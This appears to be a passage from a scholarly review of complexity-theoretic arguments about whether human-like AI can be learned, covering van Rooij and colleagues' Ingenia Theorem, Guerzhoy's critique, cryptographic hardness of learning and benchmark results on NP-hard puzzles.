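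Rich and colleagues advise scientists not to adopt a fixed procedure for finding explanations, because they might think it covered all the possibilities when it searched only a small part of them. They recommend that cognitive science tolerate an unlimited variety of approaches instead. Intractability is a weak reason for this advice, because a large and varied community can't search an exponentially large space either. Variety helps if some approaches happen to suit the mechanisms people actually have, and the theorems have no bearing on how likely that is.

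### Later versions of the claim

Van Rooij and Guest returned to the argument in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (preprint 2025, journal article 2026). They warn that psychology has weak theoretical foundations and AI researchers have a history of mistaking their products for theories of cognition or even for minds. They use the 2024 theorem to argue that psychologists should not study AI systems in place of people.

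The journal article is more cautious than the preprint. In the preprint, van Rooij and Guest claim that AI systems "cannot possibly" imitate people's thinking and behaviour reliably. In the article, they claim only that the systems cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable, "domain-general" way. The later claim allows that a system could imitate people well in a limited area, such as answering questions about timetables. This is closer to the 2024 paper's distinction between narrow tasks and general abilities, but it still assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour.

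The article also contains an argument that doesn't depend on intractability. Van Rooij and Guest would not accept an AI system as a theory of how people think even if it predicted their behaviour accurately. A tide table predicts high water without explaining it, and a program that predicted everyone's answers might likewise not explain how people arrive at them.

In an announcement of the article by her university, Radboud, van Rooij gives a more practical reason for caution. She says universities ask researchers to publish as many papers as possible, but good science is slow, and researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". In 2024 she and her co-authors had claimed that nobody could automate creating or explaining minds. Her advice in the announcement is much easier to accept than that claim, because it would be reasonable even if a program that answered like a person were easy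 to find.

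## The objection that the proof is not about human data

The proof of the Ingenia Theorem runs an imagined learner on data sources built from logical puzzles. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that a program could be good at learning from human behaviour but useless on such puzzles. If so, the proof does not rule that program out. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his critique in 2026.

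### Two distributions called D

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of behaviours that people may display in different situations. In their informal statement of AI-by-Learning, the aim is to find an algorithm with human-like behaviour. In the formal statement, the input is only a number K and "a way of sampling from a distribution D", and the distribution doesn't have to come from people. Perfect-vs-Chance also has a distribution called D, which produces bit strings, each with a one-bit answer.

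In the proof, van Rooij and colleagues take "an arbitrary instance" of Perfect-vs-Chance and have the learner draw its examples from that instance's distribution D. They call the strings "situations" and the bits "behaviours", but the pairs need not resemble anything a person has ever done.

Suppose an engineer has a learner that predicts the same answer for similar questions. After training on the fact that a blue whale is not a fish, it predicts that a grey whale isn't one either. This learner might do well on human answers, but it may do no better than guessing on one of Hirahara's sources, where the answer is "yes" if the bits in certain positions add up to an odd number. Changing one bit in any of those positions reverses the answer, so questions that look almost identical often have opposite answers. If the learner does no better than guessing, the procedure in the proof would wrongly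 output "chance" for a perfect source. But the procedure was supposed to solve an intractable problem quickly, so we should expect it to fail, and the learner can still be good at predicting human answers without contradicting the proof.

Guerzhoy concludes that the paper's argument requires D to mean two different things. If D can be any distribution, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning is just the problem of learning an arbitrary function from examples. He adds that learning theorists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that some functions can't be learned. If D is the distribution of human behaviour, the name "AI-by-Learning" fits, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to that version of the problem.

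The original text supports Guerzhoy's objection. The formal definition and the proof concern arbitrary distributions, while the conclusions about minds require the human distribution. Guerzhoy is a little unfair in treating the general result as already known, since Valiant's argument needed secure ciphers and Hirahara's theorem doesn't. But his objection still holds, because the newer proof also covers only the general case.

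The theorem implies that every fast learning method fails on some source, but van Rooij and colleagues need human behaviour to be a source on which every fast method fails. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as every key could fail to open some door even if each door had a key that opened it.

Learning to imitate a single human source cannot be intractable in the technical sense if a fast program within the size limit generates that source's behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. If that program is fast and small enough, a method that ignores its examples and prints the program solves the problem for that source. Nobody knows how to write this method, but tractability only requires that it exist. Similarly, for any single guest list, some one-line program gives the right answer. Guerzhoy makes the same point when he says that a good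 model exists for any particular computable function. A theorem showing that learning from people is intractable would therefore have to cover a class of sources varied enough to make learning hard but still recognisably human.

### Photographs

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have labelled with what they show. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, every step of the proof stays the same, so it would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that labelled them well. Its first choice from a thousand categories was right more than half the time, while a random guess would be right once in a thousand.

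If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that an even simpler task is intractable: judging whether a grey image is darker than 128 on average, where each point has a brightness from 0 to 255. Yet a learner that knows to look at average brightness can sort its examples from dark to bright and answer "yes" only for images darker than the darkest "no" example. After 90 random examples, there is a 99% chance that it will be wrong about at most 5% of new images.

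Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that labelling photographs is a narrow task, like chess, and that they never claimed narrow tasks were intractable. However, no step of their proof uses the breadth of human abilities, so the proof applies equally to narrow and broad tasks. They could also point out that photographs have a limited size, whereas intractability concerns inputs that keep growing. That is a fair point about ImageNet, but images in the brightness task have no size limit.

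An argument that would also prove something false contains a mistake, even if its conclusion is true. The photographs therefore show that the proof has to use some fact about human behaviour that isn't also true of average brightness, though they don't show that human behaviour is easy to learn.

Satisfiability is NP-complete in general but easy when each condition has only two parts. Someone who wants to prove that drawing up a school's timetable is hard therefore has to show that timetables include the hard lists of conditions, not just that they are lists of conditions. To complete their argument, Van Rooij and colleagues would likewise have to show that human behaviour includes the hard sources.

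Protein folding is a similar case. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape is NP-hard in general. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the proteins found in nature are a small and very regular subset, and that this explains the success of AlphaFold, a program that learned to predict their shapes from known structures and evolutionary records. In the essay's words, "The problem is not hard, it's just big." Biologists needed a working program to learn this, because they couldn't have inferred it from the NP-hardness proof or from the mere fact that natural proteins are special. The regularities in human behaviour may or may not be as helpful, and the only way to find out is to study them.

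### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks it makes sense to look for a reduction from a known hard problem to learning human behaviour, although no such reduction exists if the learning problem isn't hard. He sees several barriers.

One objection is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues define exactly how often a program must give an acceptable answer, but they don't define which questions people meet or which answers are human-like. Saying that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary wouldn't be enough, because it has a lot of structure. Guerzhoy mentions that natural images have parts within parts, and that people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Questions have structure too. Very few strings of letters are questions, and people who are asked the same question in different words usually give the same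 answer.

A theorist could look for a part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn, rather than describe all of it. People with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so human data might include results of computations that no fast learner could work out from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary algorithms, since their working memory is small. He also doubts that the unlearnable examples would be interesting.

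For instance, suppose Ann has a long secret list of random 0s and 1s. Each time somebody asks her a yes/no question, she crosses off the next digit and gives the wrong answer if it is a 1. This is a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each part of its random key only once. No learner can predict Ann's answers, and her sister can't either, so a machine that couldn't predict them would be no less human-like.

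The secret could also be a procedure. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post about tasks that machine learning fails at, describes a game in which one player secretly writes down a random circuit and the other tries to learn from examples what it computes. Under standard assumptions, the second player has no fast way to do this. A person could be the first player and work out the circuit's outputs on paper. But a program can follow the circuit's description if she includes it in her question, and if she keeps it secret, other people can't work out the circuit either.

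Many procedures aren't secret. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled code, and a learner that saw only texts and codes would probably never discover the rule. But the standard hash functions are public, and internet text includes programs that compute them. Guerzhoy suspects that Python code already exists for any procedure of this kind that people are known to follow, and that learning would very likely be tractable if the training data included that code. Examples that include people's written working might also be easier to learn from than examples that give only the result. He accepts that nobody has code that behaves like a person in general.

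This repair is also difficult because AI-by-Learning only requires a program to do slightly better than guessing on average. Suppose a share h of all yes/no questions is impossible to learn, and a program gets half of those right and all the others right. Its overall score is 1 − h/2, so keeping it below 55% would require more than 90% of the questions people face to be unlearnable. The low standard makes the theorem impressive for arbitrary sources, but it makes the same result much harder to prove for people. A theorist could instead try to prove only that no program reaches 99%. Then only slightly more than 2% of questions would need to be unlearnable, but the proof would show that machines can't imitate people almost perfectly, not that they can't do so "even approximately".

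A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learner find some patterns more readily than others. Suppose that each question has three bits and a yes-or-no answer, and that a learner has seen the answers to seven of the eight possible questions. Two rules fit those seven answers, and they disagree about the eighth. A learner with no preference between them can only guess. The "No Free Lunch" theorems generalise this by showing that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

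Some methods work much better than others on particular kinds of problems. Convolutional networks, long the standard choice for recognising images, look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to recognise an ear in the top left corner can also recognise one in the bottom right. This approach suits photographs but would be useless for a table of random numbers.

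The Ingenia Theorem goes beyond the No Free Lunch theorems because it covers sources that a short program predicts perfectly. For such a source, a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a good program. There are about 2 × 10^301 programs of at most 1,000 bits. If one of them is always right, then with about 7,000 random examples there is a 99% chance that every program that is wrong more than 10% of the time will fail on at least one example. A learner could then safely choose any program that fits all the examples, but might have to test an astronomical number to find one. The theorem implies that no fast method can avoid this kind of search on every source.

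Since Dr. Ingenia may use any method, she may also use any inductive bias, and Guerzhoy grants that bias is "not directly an issue" in the 2024 paper. The theorem implies only that every bias is wrong for some source of data. A bias that fails on Hirahara's puzzles might suit human conversation as well as convolutional networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that does. He cites the philosopher David Hume for the view that our ability to learn from experience depends on what our universe happens to be like. Showing that learning from people must fail therefore requires evidence about people as well as mathematics.

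Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. He doesn't claim that their proof could be repaired or that machines can learn to answer as people do. He also doesn't dispute Hirahara's theorem or the procedure that turns a fully general learner into a detector.

### The argument from evolution

In a 2026 workshop paper classifying sceptical arguments about language models, Guerzhoy calls the Ingenia Theorem a "paradigmatic example" of a claim about learnability. He means a claim that language models can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. This doesn't quite fit the theorem, because a learner can have enough data and still not have enough time, as with the 1,000-bit programs. Van Rooij and colleagues also conflate data and time when they say that scaling up would take an astronomical amount of resources,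 such as "time and number of samples".

Guerzhoy finds that many other sceptical arguments are also about learnability, even when they seem not to be. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they thought no model trained purely on text could. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums. If Bender and Koller's claim was about what such models could learn, one successful model was enough to refute it. A model could likewise refute the claim that the Ingenia Theorem applies to people, though not the theorem itself.

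The workshop paper also makes a new argument from the fact that people exist. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. Suppose that producing such creatures is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP. Then, Guerzhoy argues, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He allows that the unlikely event might have happened, because even very improbable things happen somewhere in a large enough universe, and only creatures who can talk are able to ask why they exist. But he finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a few complexity theorists do. He therefore thinks that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

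This argument leaves out the possibility that a problem is intractable in general while many of its instances are easy, which Guerzhoy relies on in his critique of the theorem. Evolution may have faced an easy instance, so someone can believe that people are physical, that P ≠ NP and that the Ingenia Theorem is true without believing in a miracle. The argument is more effective against a sceptic who holds that producing human-level language users is hard in itself. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude something close to this from the theorem, although they are talking about engineers who learn from examples.

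Evolution also had an easier task than Dr. Ingenia, who has to match the behaviour of existing people, at least roughly. Evolution had no set target, so creatures with quite different minds and languages would have counted as a success too.

A sceptic can also reply that evolution had enormous resources. As a rough estimate, suppose that 10^30 new cells have formed every year for four billion years, or about 4 × 10^39 in total. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^14 years just to count them. If producing a mind takes that many trials, it would be impractical for an engineer even though the number isn't exponential.

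But even these resources are tiny compared with what an exponential search would need. If every one of those cells had tried a different design, evolution could have tested all the designs that fit into about 130 bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. So unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky, it must have built on partial successes instead of searching blindly, which means that the problem had some structure that made it easier. The reply therefore shows that engineers may not be able to repeat what evolution did, but it doesn't support the claim that the task requires exponential time.

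Engineers also don't have to start where evolution started. AlphaFold learned from proteins that evolution had already selected, and language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. This could save most of the work, or very little, because the output of a finished program, such as an encrypted message, may reveal almost nothing about how the program works.

Children are a better comparison than evolution. Within a few years, a child learns to answer questions roughly as the people around her do, and she would have learned equally well in a different community. If brains are computers, as van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, then a fast method for learning human behaviour from human surroundings already exists. Children's learning doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody expects children to learn Hirahara's puzzles, but it is hard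 to reconcile with the claim that human behaviour is intractable to learn.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children don't learn only from examples. They also ask questions, try things out and get corrected, and they start with abilities that evolved over a very long time. Noam Chomsky and his co-authors, in a newspaper article that Guerzhoy discusses, likewise stress how quickly children acquire language from very little data. Guerzhoy suggests that they may be attributing this to innate structure. If children's learning depends mostly on that structure, the hard part is building a learner as well prepared as a child. That could be extremely difficult, but the Ingenia Theorem doesn't establish how difficult.

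### How the theorem's authors could respond

Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, although van Rooij and Guest were still relying on the theorem in 2026. The 2024 paper does suggest some replies.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound. They argue that because Dr. Ingenia has so many advantages, real engineers must face a problem at least as hard as hers. That follows only if the two problems are otherwise the same, but her method has to work on every source, while the engineers' method only has to work on people. Her problem could therefore be intractable even if theirs is not, despite her advantages.

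Defenders of the proof could say that a method for building human-like AI has to be general because engineers don't know in advance what pattern human behaviour follows. Learning theorists usually define the task this way, so van Rooij and colleagues' formal definition is a normal one. In the standard model that Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) describe, a learner must be able to learn every function that circuits of polynomial size can compute, whatever distribution the examples come from. Some theorists find this too demanding and consider only distributions that a fast program can sample from, but the distributions Hirahara uses already meet that condition.

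Theorists use this definition because it guarantees that a learner will work on any source in the class, even if the engineer knows nothing else about that source. A learner that doesn't satisfy it may still work well on the data the engineer has. Engineers also know a good deal about human behaviour before they start, and they can choose between learners by testing them on human data. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a method will learn to imitate people because it can learn anything, but a weak objection to the claim that a method suits human language in particular.

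The most promising defence is that human behaviour is almost unrestricted. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human intelligence as "able to incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". If so, human behaviour may include sources as hard as Hirahara's.

However, D describes how likely people are to do things, not what they can do. Anyone could type a random string of a hundred letters, but people seldom do, and a program could answer nearly all questions well without being able to predict such strings. People who do solve unfamiliar problems mostly use methods they could explain or that somebody taught them.

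A defender could try to avoid this by considering every possible community instead of the people who actually exist. One of these communities could have a custom of answering questions by a rule that no fast learner can work out from examples. But each generation would have to pass the custom on to the next. If brains are ordinary computers, children couldn't learn the rule just by listening to adults' answers. The adults would have to explain it, and their explanations would then be part of the human behaviour from which Dr. Ingenia draws her examples.

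## How the verdict changes with the modelling assumptions

Besides the source of the examples, these results depend on whether a method must handle every question or only most of them, which answers are acceptable, how long the questions can get, what the answerer may have stored in advance, and how long a learned program may be.

### Typical questions

Suppose 7,825 dinner guests, numbered 1 to 7,825, must be divided between two rooms. Three guests must not all share a room if the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. This is the seating problem with three-person conditions again, with 2^7,825 possible plans. Yet in 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to prove that no plan works. The proof filled about 200 terabytes, but a supercomputer produced it in about two days. The philosophers Dean and Naibo discuss this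 result in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* as an example of what automated methods can do.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, gives more examples of large problems that programs solve in practice. These include planning problems with millions of logical conditions and finding a shortest tour through 85,900 cities.

Small problems can also be hard. Suppose each condition in a satisfiability problem has three parts, chosen at random. If there are few conditions per variable, nearly every list of conditions has a solution, and simple methods find it. If there are very many, nearly every list contains a contradiction, which becomes easier to find as the number of conditions grows. Lists go from nearly always solvable to nearly always unsolvable at about 4.27 conditions per variable. Near this point, a list with several hundred variables can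 be too hard for solvers that handle far larger industrial problems. Industrial problems probably have regularities that help solvers, because people design things in parts, but nobody fully understands why solvers do so well on them.

If only typical questions matter, a proof of NP-hardness doesn't settle whether answering is hard. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on typical inputs generated by a fast program.

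The limit on a single pass through a language model is less sensitive to this change, because typical lists of rearrangements are about as hard as the worst ones. Suppose a device could find the final order of five cups in one pass for 99% of random lists. To use it on a particular list, one could add a random shuffle after each rearrangement, undo it before the next, and merge the neighbouring steps. Each merged step is then a random rearrangement, and the final order differs from the original only by the last shuffle, which is easy to undo. Repeating this with new shuffles and taking the most common result would almost always give the right answer for any list.

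*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires exact learning, which means learning a rule that works on every input, not just typical ones. It cites experiments in which transformers learned shortcuts that worked almost perfectly on inputs like their training examples but not on different ones. Exact learning is a reasonable standard for arithmetic, because a child who has learned long addition can apply it to longer numbers. It makes less sense for "Was the film any good?", which has no exact rule to learn.

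### Acceptable answers

A system that is allowed to reply "I can't tell" to every question can avoid ever being wrong. Even if it may give this reply to only 1% of questions, NP-hardness need not matter.

Suppose that strings of bits starting with seven 1s encode satisfiability problems, and that the right answer to every other string is "no". Answering every string correctly is NP-hard. But only one string in 128 starts with seven 1s, so a system that replied "I can't tell" to those and "no" to the rest would answer more than 99% of strings correctly and never give a wrong answer.

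The reply "I don't know" also causes a problem for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues count an answer as human-like if people might give it in that situation, and people might say "I don't know" to almost any question. If this answer is always acceptable and most other strings are not, a program that always gives it easily meets their standard, and Dr. Ingenia could write that program without looking at any examples.

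They could avoid this by requiring the program to give each answer about as often as people do. Their proof would still work, because each question in Hirahara's sources has only one right answer. But human data would then have to meet a much higher standard than the one they describe.

Accepting nearly optimal answers helps with some questions. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a tour of 10,000 km, that difference would be less than 5 km. This should satisfy somebody who wants a short route, but it may not help somebody who asks whether any route is shorter than 9,999 km.

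### Questions of limited length

Intractability concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but the questions people ask have limited length. Aaronson acknowledges this tension in his argument that a lookup table could pass the Turing test, which relies on a finite limit on conversation length. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. Aaronson is unsure whether it makes sense to extend the test to conversations of any length. To the extent that it does, he wants to know whether the resources needed to pass grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the conversation.

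If inputs have a maximum length, no problem is intractable in the technical sense, but it may still be impossible to solve in practice. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved this in 1974 for a logical language for statements about whole numbers. A circuit that correctly judges whether each statement of up to 610 characters is true needs at least 10^125 gates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Storing the answers wouldn't help, because a lookup table can also be built as a circuit.

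Nobody has proved anything similar for ordinary questions, or even for NP-complete problems. The best known lower bounds for problems in NP are only a few gates per bit of input. So no known theorem shows that paragraph-length questions are too hard for any machine, even if we assume P ≠ NP, because that assumption doesn't determine the input length at which the required computation becomes unmanageable.

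### Stored answers

Aaronson's lookup table would need about 2^(10^20) rows, and the number would double with every further bit of conversation. In his view, a sceptic could still claim that any program able to pass the Turing test needs an amount of time, memory or program text that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no program is much more efficient than the table. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for this and sees little hope of proving it, since nobody can prove even that P ≠ NP. Someone who thinks the brain is an efficient computer will reject the sceptic's claim.

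Language models are too small to work like this table. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters could store a yes/no answer for every 36-bit string, but 36 bits is only about four characters. To answer longer questions, it has to combine what it has stored.

People also use stored knowledge to answer hard questions. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Anyone who had read about it could say at once that it was prime, although finding this out had taken a large computing project. But stored knowledge may help with one question and not with another that has the same content. In an example Aaronson borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can work out that 43 × 37 = 40² − 3² = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591.

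Stored work probably can't make NP-complete problems easy in general. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if a polynomial amount of stored help for each input length were enough to solve these problems in polynomial time, a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP would collapse. Most theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely.

### Longer programs

The Ingenia Theorem also depends on the size limit K. It applies to methods that must work for every K, including very tight limits, so it doesn't show that the problem is still hard when Dr. Ingenia has plenty of memory.

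Suppose each question is 1,000 bits long and comes from one of two sources. A 200-bit program answers every question from the first source correctly, but no program under 500 bits does noticeably better than guessing on the second. A learner that may write a program of at most 499 bits can succeed only on the first source, so if it succeeds, that must be the source it has.

If the learner may write 1,100 bits, it can write down the list of positions that Gaussian elimination finds in Hirahara's sources, so it predicts both sources perfectly. The proof then fails because the learner's success no longer distinguishes the two sources.

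Hirahara proved that the two cases are hard to tell apart even when the perfect program has s bits and every program of up to s × n^ε bits fails on the chance source, where ε = 1/(log log n)^c for some constant c. The proof of the Ingenia Theorem therefore still works if the learner's program may be up to n^ε times as long as the shortest perfect one. For questions of a million bits, using base-2 logarithms, this factor is about 25 if c = 1 and about 2 if c = 2.

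Raising the factor to 1.01n would be a breakthrough. Hirahara shows that it would rule out Heuristica, one of five possible worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Heuristica, some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but every problem in NP is easy on typical inputs.

If we live in Heuristica, the Ingenia Theorem could be true even though Dr. Ingenia could succeed by buying more memory. Hirahara and Nanashima had already proved that if NP is easy on typical inputs, as it is in Heuristica, a fast learner exists for all functions that small circuits can compute. The learner works for any distribution of questions that a small circuit can sample from, as long as the program it writes is allowed to be longer than the shortest possible one. Dr. Ingenia could therefore learn any yes/no behaviour of this kind. Most theorists doubt that we live in Heuristica,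 but nobody has ruled it out.

### What cryptography adds

Finding a short program that fits some examples is a search problem in NP, because one can check a program by running it. If P = NP, learning would be easy. But P ≠ NP may not imply that learning is hard, even for typical puzzles.

Suppose a quizmaster wants to stump a contestant. In Heuristica, one of Impagliazzo's possible worlds, he has no fast way to come up with hard puzzles. In Pessiland, another of these worlds, he can come up with hard puzzles, but not with ones he knows the answers to. If there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, he can choose an answer first and build a hard puzzle around it. The hardness of learning is closely related to cryptography because a source of examples also has to supply an answer with each question.

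Nobody knows whether we live in Pessiland. Hirahara and Nanashima show in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that the answer depends on how hard it is, on average, to estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts a source well. Program length is therefore central to the theory of learning, not just a detail of van Rooij and colleagues' definition.

If one-way functions exist, the secure ciphers in Valiant's argument do too, and the size limit no longer matters. In 1993, Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that breaking secret-key ciphers is possible exactly when learning is easy on average. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) uses a different cryptographic assumption to show that even shallow neural networks are hard to learn when their inputs follow a normal distribution. Engineers successfully train much deeper networks, so their data evidently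 don't come from the hard cases.

Another possibility is witness encryption, which locks a message with a puzzle. Anyone with a solution can read the message, but if the puzzle has no solution, nobody can. Suppose the host of the dinner party locks many random yes/no answers with her seating conditions and uses each locked answer as a question. If a seating plan exists, a short program that contains it can unlock every answer. If no plan exists, no fast program of polynomial length does noticeably better than guessing. A learner that answered well whenever a short, fast program could do so would therefore reveal whether a seating plan exists.

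In *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning*, Goldberg and Kabanets prove that witness encryption exists exactly when a certain kind of reduction shows that learning is NP-hard without a tight size limit. Cryptographers have proposed methods of witness encryption, but nobody has proved any of them secure. Goldberg and Kabanets also prove NP-hardness for some unusual kinds of program, such as circuits that can consult a given random string, without assuming that witness encryption exists or imposing a size limit.

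*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) avoids the size limit by restricting the number of examples. It proves that if fast learners for a broad family of problems could always succeed with close to the smallest possible number of examples, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm. The result covers learners that output long programs, but it doesn't rule out fast learning from many more examples.

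Guerzhoy's objection applies to all these results too, because people's answers may be easier to learn than encrypted messages.

### Is complexity a barrier to AI?

Gwern's essay is a reply to people who think complexity theory limits how powerful AI can become. One of them, the writer Ramez Naam, considers an AI that is twice as intelligent as the team that built it. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, this AI can design a mind only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam concludes that an AI couldn't rapidly improve itself without limit.

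Gwern replies that this kind of argument needs a long chain of premises: that real tasks are hard, that greater ability lets a machine solve only slightly larger problems, and that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. He doubts all three. Besides exploiting typical inputs and using approximations, a machine can specialise or change the task. For example, warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that robots don't have to find their way as people do. Similarly, a system that can't answer a vague question could ask what the questioner means.

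He also argues that machines can be much faster than people and therefore handle inputs several times larger. This is true for a method that takes n² steps, where a thousandfold increase in speed allows inputs about 32 times as long. Exponential methods gain much less. If each extra guest adds a third to the host's work, the same increase in speed lets her seat only 24 more guests. But even a small advantage could matter. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-complete problems, because they would only need imperfect methods that are better than ours.

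This convincingly answers the claim that NP-hardness keeps machines below human level, because NP-hardness limits people as well. It is less relevant to the Ingenia Theorem, which is about whether engineers can find a human-like program, not how well such a program could perform.

A sceptic can also reply that most of Gwern's examples are narrow tasks, where engineers can study the inputs and choose suitable methods. Nobody has described a restriction that makes open-ended questions easy.

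The lack of a known structure that makes open-ended questions easy is a good reason not to assume that they are easy, but it is weak evidence that they are hard. Engineers solved large industrial satisfiability problems before anyone could say exactly what made them easy, and the questions people answer may likewise have a helpful structure that nobody has described.

### Does language make reasoning tractable?

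The philosopher Rothschild (2025) suggests in *Language and Thought* that that structure might come from natural language. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language can reason well across many subjects, and concludes that natural language "makes general inference computationally tractable."

His explanation is that language compresses information. Thirty seconds of low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, almost as much as all of *War and Peace*. In one example, he asks a language model what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. The question contains the few facts that matter and leaves out the colour of the wall and the pattern on the carpet.

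Compression shortens the input, but it doesn't make reasoning tractable in the technical sense, because the work still grows just as fast with the length of the input. A question with three hundred seating conditions fits on a few pages, and answering every English question of this kind is NP-hard.

Rothschild's observation suggests that typical questions may be easier than the situations they describe. Someone who asks about the table has already decided which facts are relevant, so part of Fodor's problem is solved before the answerer begins. But Rothschild offers evidence for this from the performance of AI systems, not a proof. Compression may also be only part of the explanation for that performance, because text contains a great deal of reasoning that people have already done, and language models may benefit from it.

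### Mathematical questions

Dean and Naibo, by contrast, argue that important open questions in mathematics will remain hard for AI. They start from the general problem of deciding whether a statement follows from given axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this. A program can always decide statements about adding whole numbers, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the number of steps required can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the statement.

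These theorems cover infinitely many statements, but mathematicians want answers to particular ones. Dean and Naibo acknowledge this and try to connect the theorems to particular questions by looking at what automated methods had achieved by 2025. They say that the successes mostly came from searching huge numbers of cases, and concerned statements of the form "there is a number such that...". A machine can confirm a true statement of this form by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it can't confirm in this way that *every* even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

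However, a search can also confirm that a proof exists. A machine that checks possible proofs one by one will eventually find a correct one if it exists, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. Dean and Naibo accept that nothing in principle rules out an automated proof of a famous open question. Their theorems show that no method can settle every mathematical question, but their prediction about important questions depends on a track record that later systems can change.

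The table shows how several changes affect the three claims about hardness.

| Change | Computing an answer | Learning to answer | A language model's single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only typical questions count | NP-hardness no longer settles it | Hard for some sources if secure ciphers exist | Long lists of cup rearrangements are probably still too hard |
| "I don't know" is always acceptable | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial |
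| Questions have a maximum length | No longer intractable, but perhaps impractical | No longer intractable, but perhaps impractical | The TC0 theorem sets no limit |
| The answerer has a polynomial amount of stored help | NP-hard problems probably remain intractable | Someone still has to find what to store | Long lists of cup rearrangements are probably still too hard |
| The learned program may be much longer than the shortest one | No change | Van Rooij and colleagues' proof fails, but secure ciphers would still make some sources hard | No change |
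| P = NP | Every problem in NP becomes tractable | Tractable for yes/no sources that short, fast programs predict | The limit could remain |

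## What tests of language models can and cannot show

Besides making a mathematical claim, van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems will stay "off by light-years" however much they improve, and that any rigorous and unbiased test will quickly show that a system behaves differently from people. They tell anyone who finds a system very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough".

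Taken literally, that reply makes the prediction impossible to refute, because they could call any test a system passed too lenient. But they also make a more definite claim, that scaling up from trivially simple situations to ones of "human-level complexity" would take astronomical resources. People meet situations that complex every day, so researchers can check whether systems cope with them.

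Guerzhoy says only that nobody has shown whether learning from people is tractable. An optimist who accepts his criticism could go further and predict that errors on the questions people actually ask will keep falling, without the resources needed for each improvement growing exponentially.

### Puzzles of known complexity

One way to look for the effects of intractability is to give models puzzles of known complexity. *NPHardEval* (2023) used 900 puzzles of nine kinds. Three kinds were in P, such as finding the shortest path between two points. Three were NP-complete, such as deciding whether a salesman's tour below a given length exists, and three were NP-hard, such as finding the shortest tour. Each kind came in ten sizes, and larger puzzles counted for more in the score. Twelve models averaged 24% on the puzzles in P, 25% on the NP-complete ones and 2% on the NP-hard ones.

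These scores don't follow the complexity classes. The models did no worse on NP-complete puzzles than on those in P, and the steep drop came between two groups that theorists consider closely related. For example, a fast method for deciding whether a short enough tour exists would also yield a fast method for finding the shortest one. The drop probably has more to do with the form of the answer, since a model is much more likely to guess a yes-or-no answer correctly than a whole tour.

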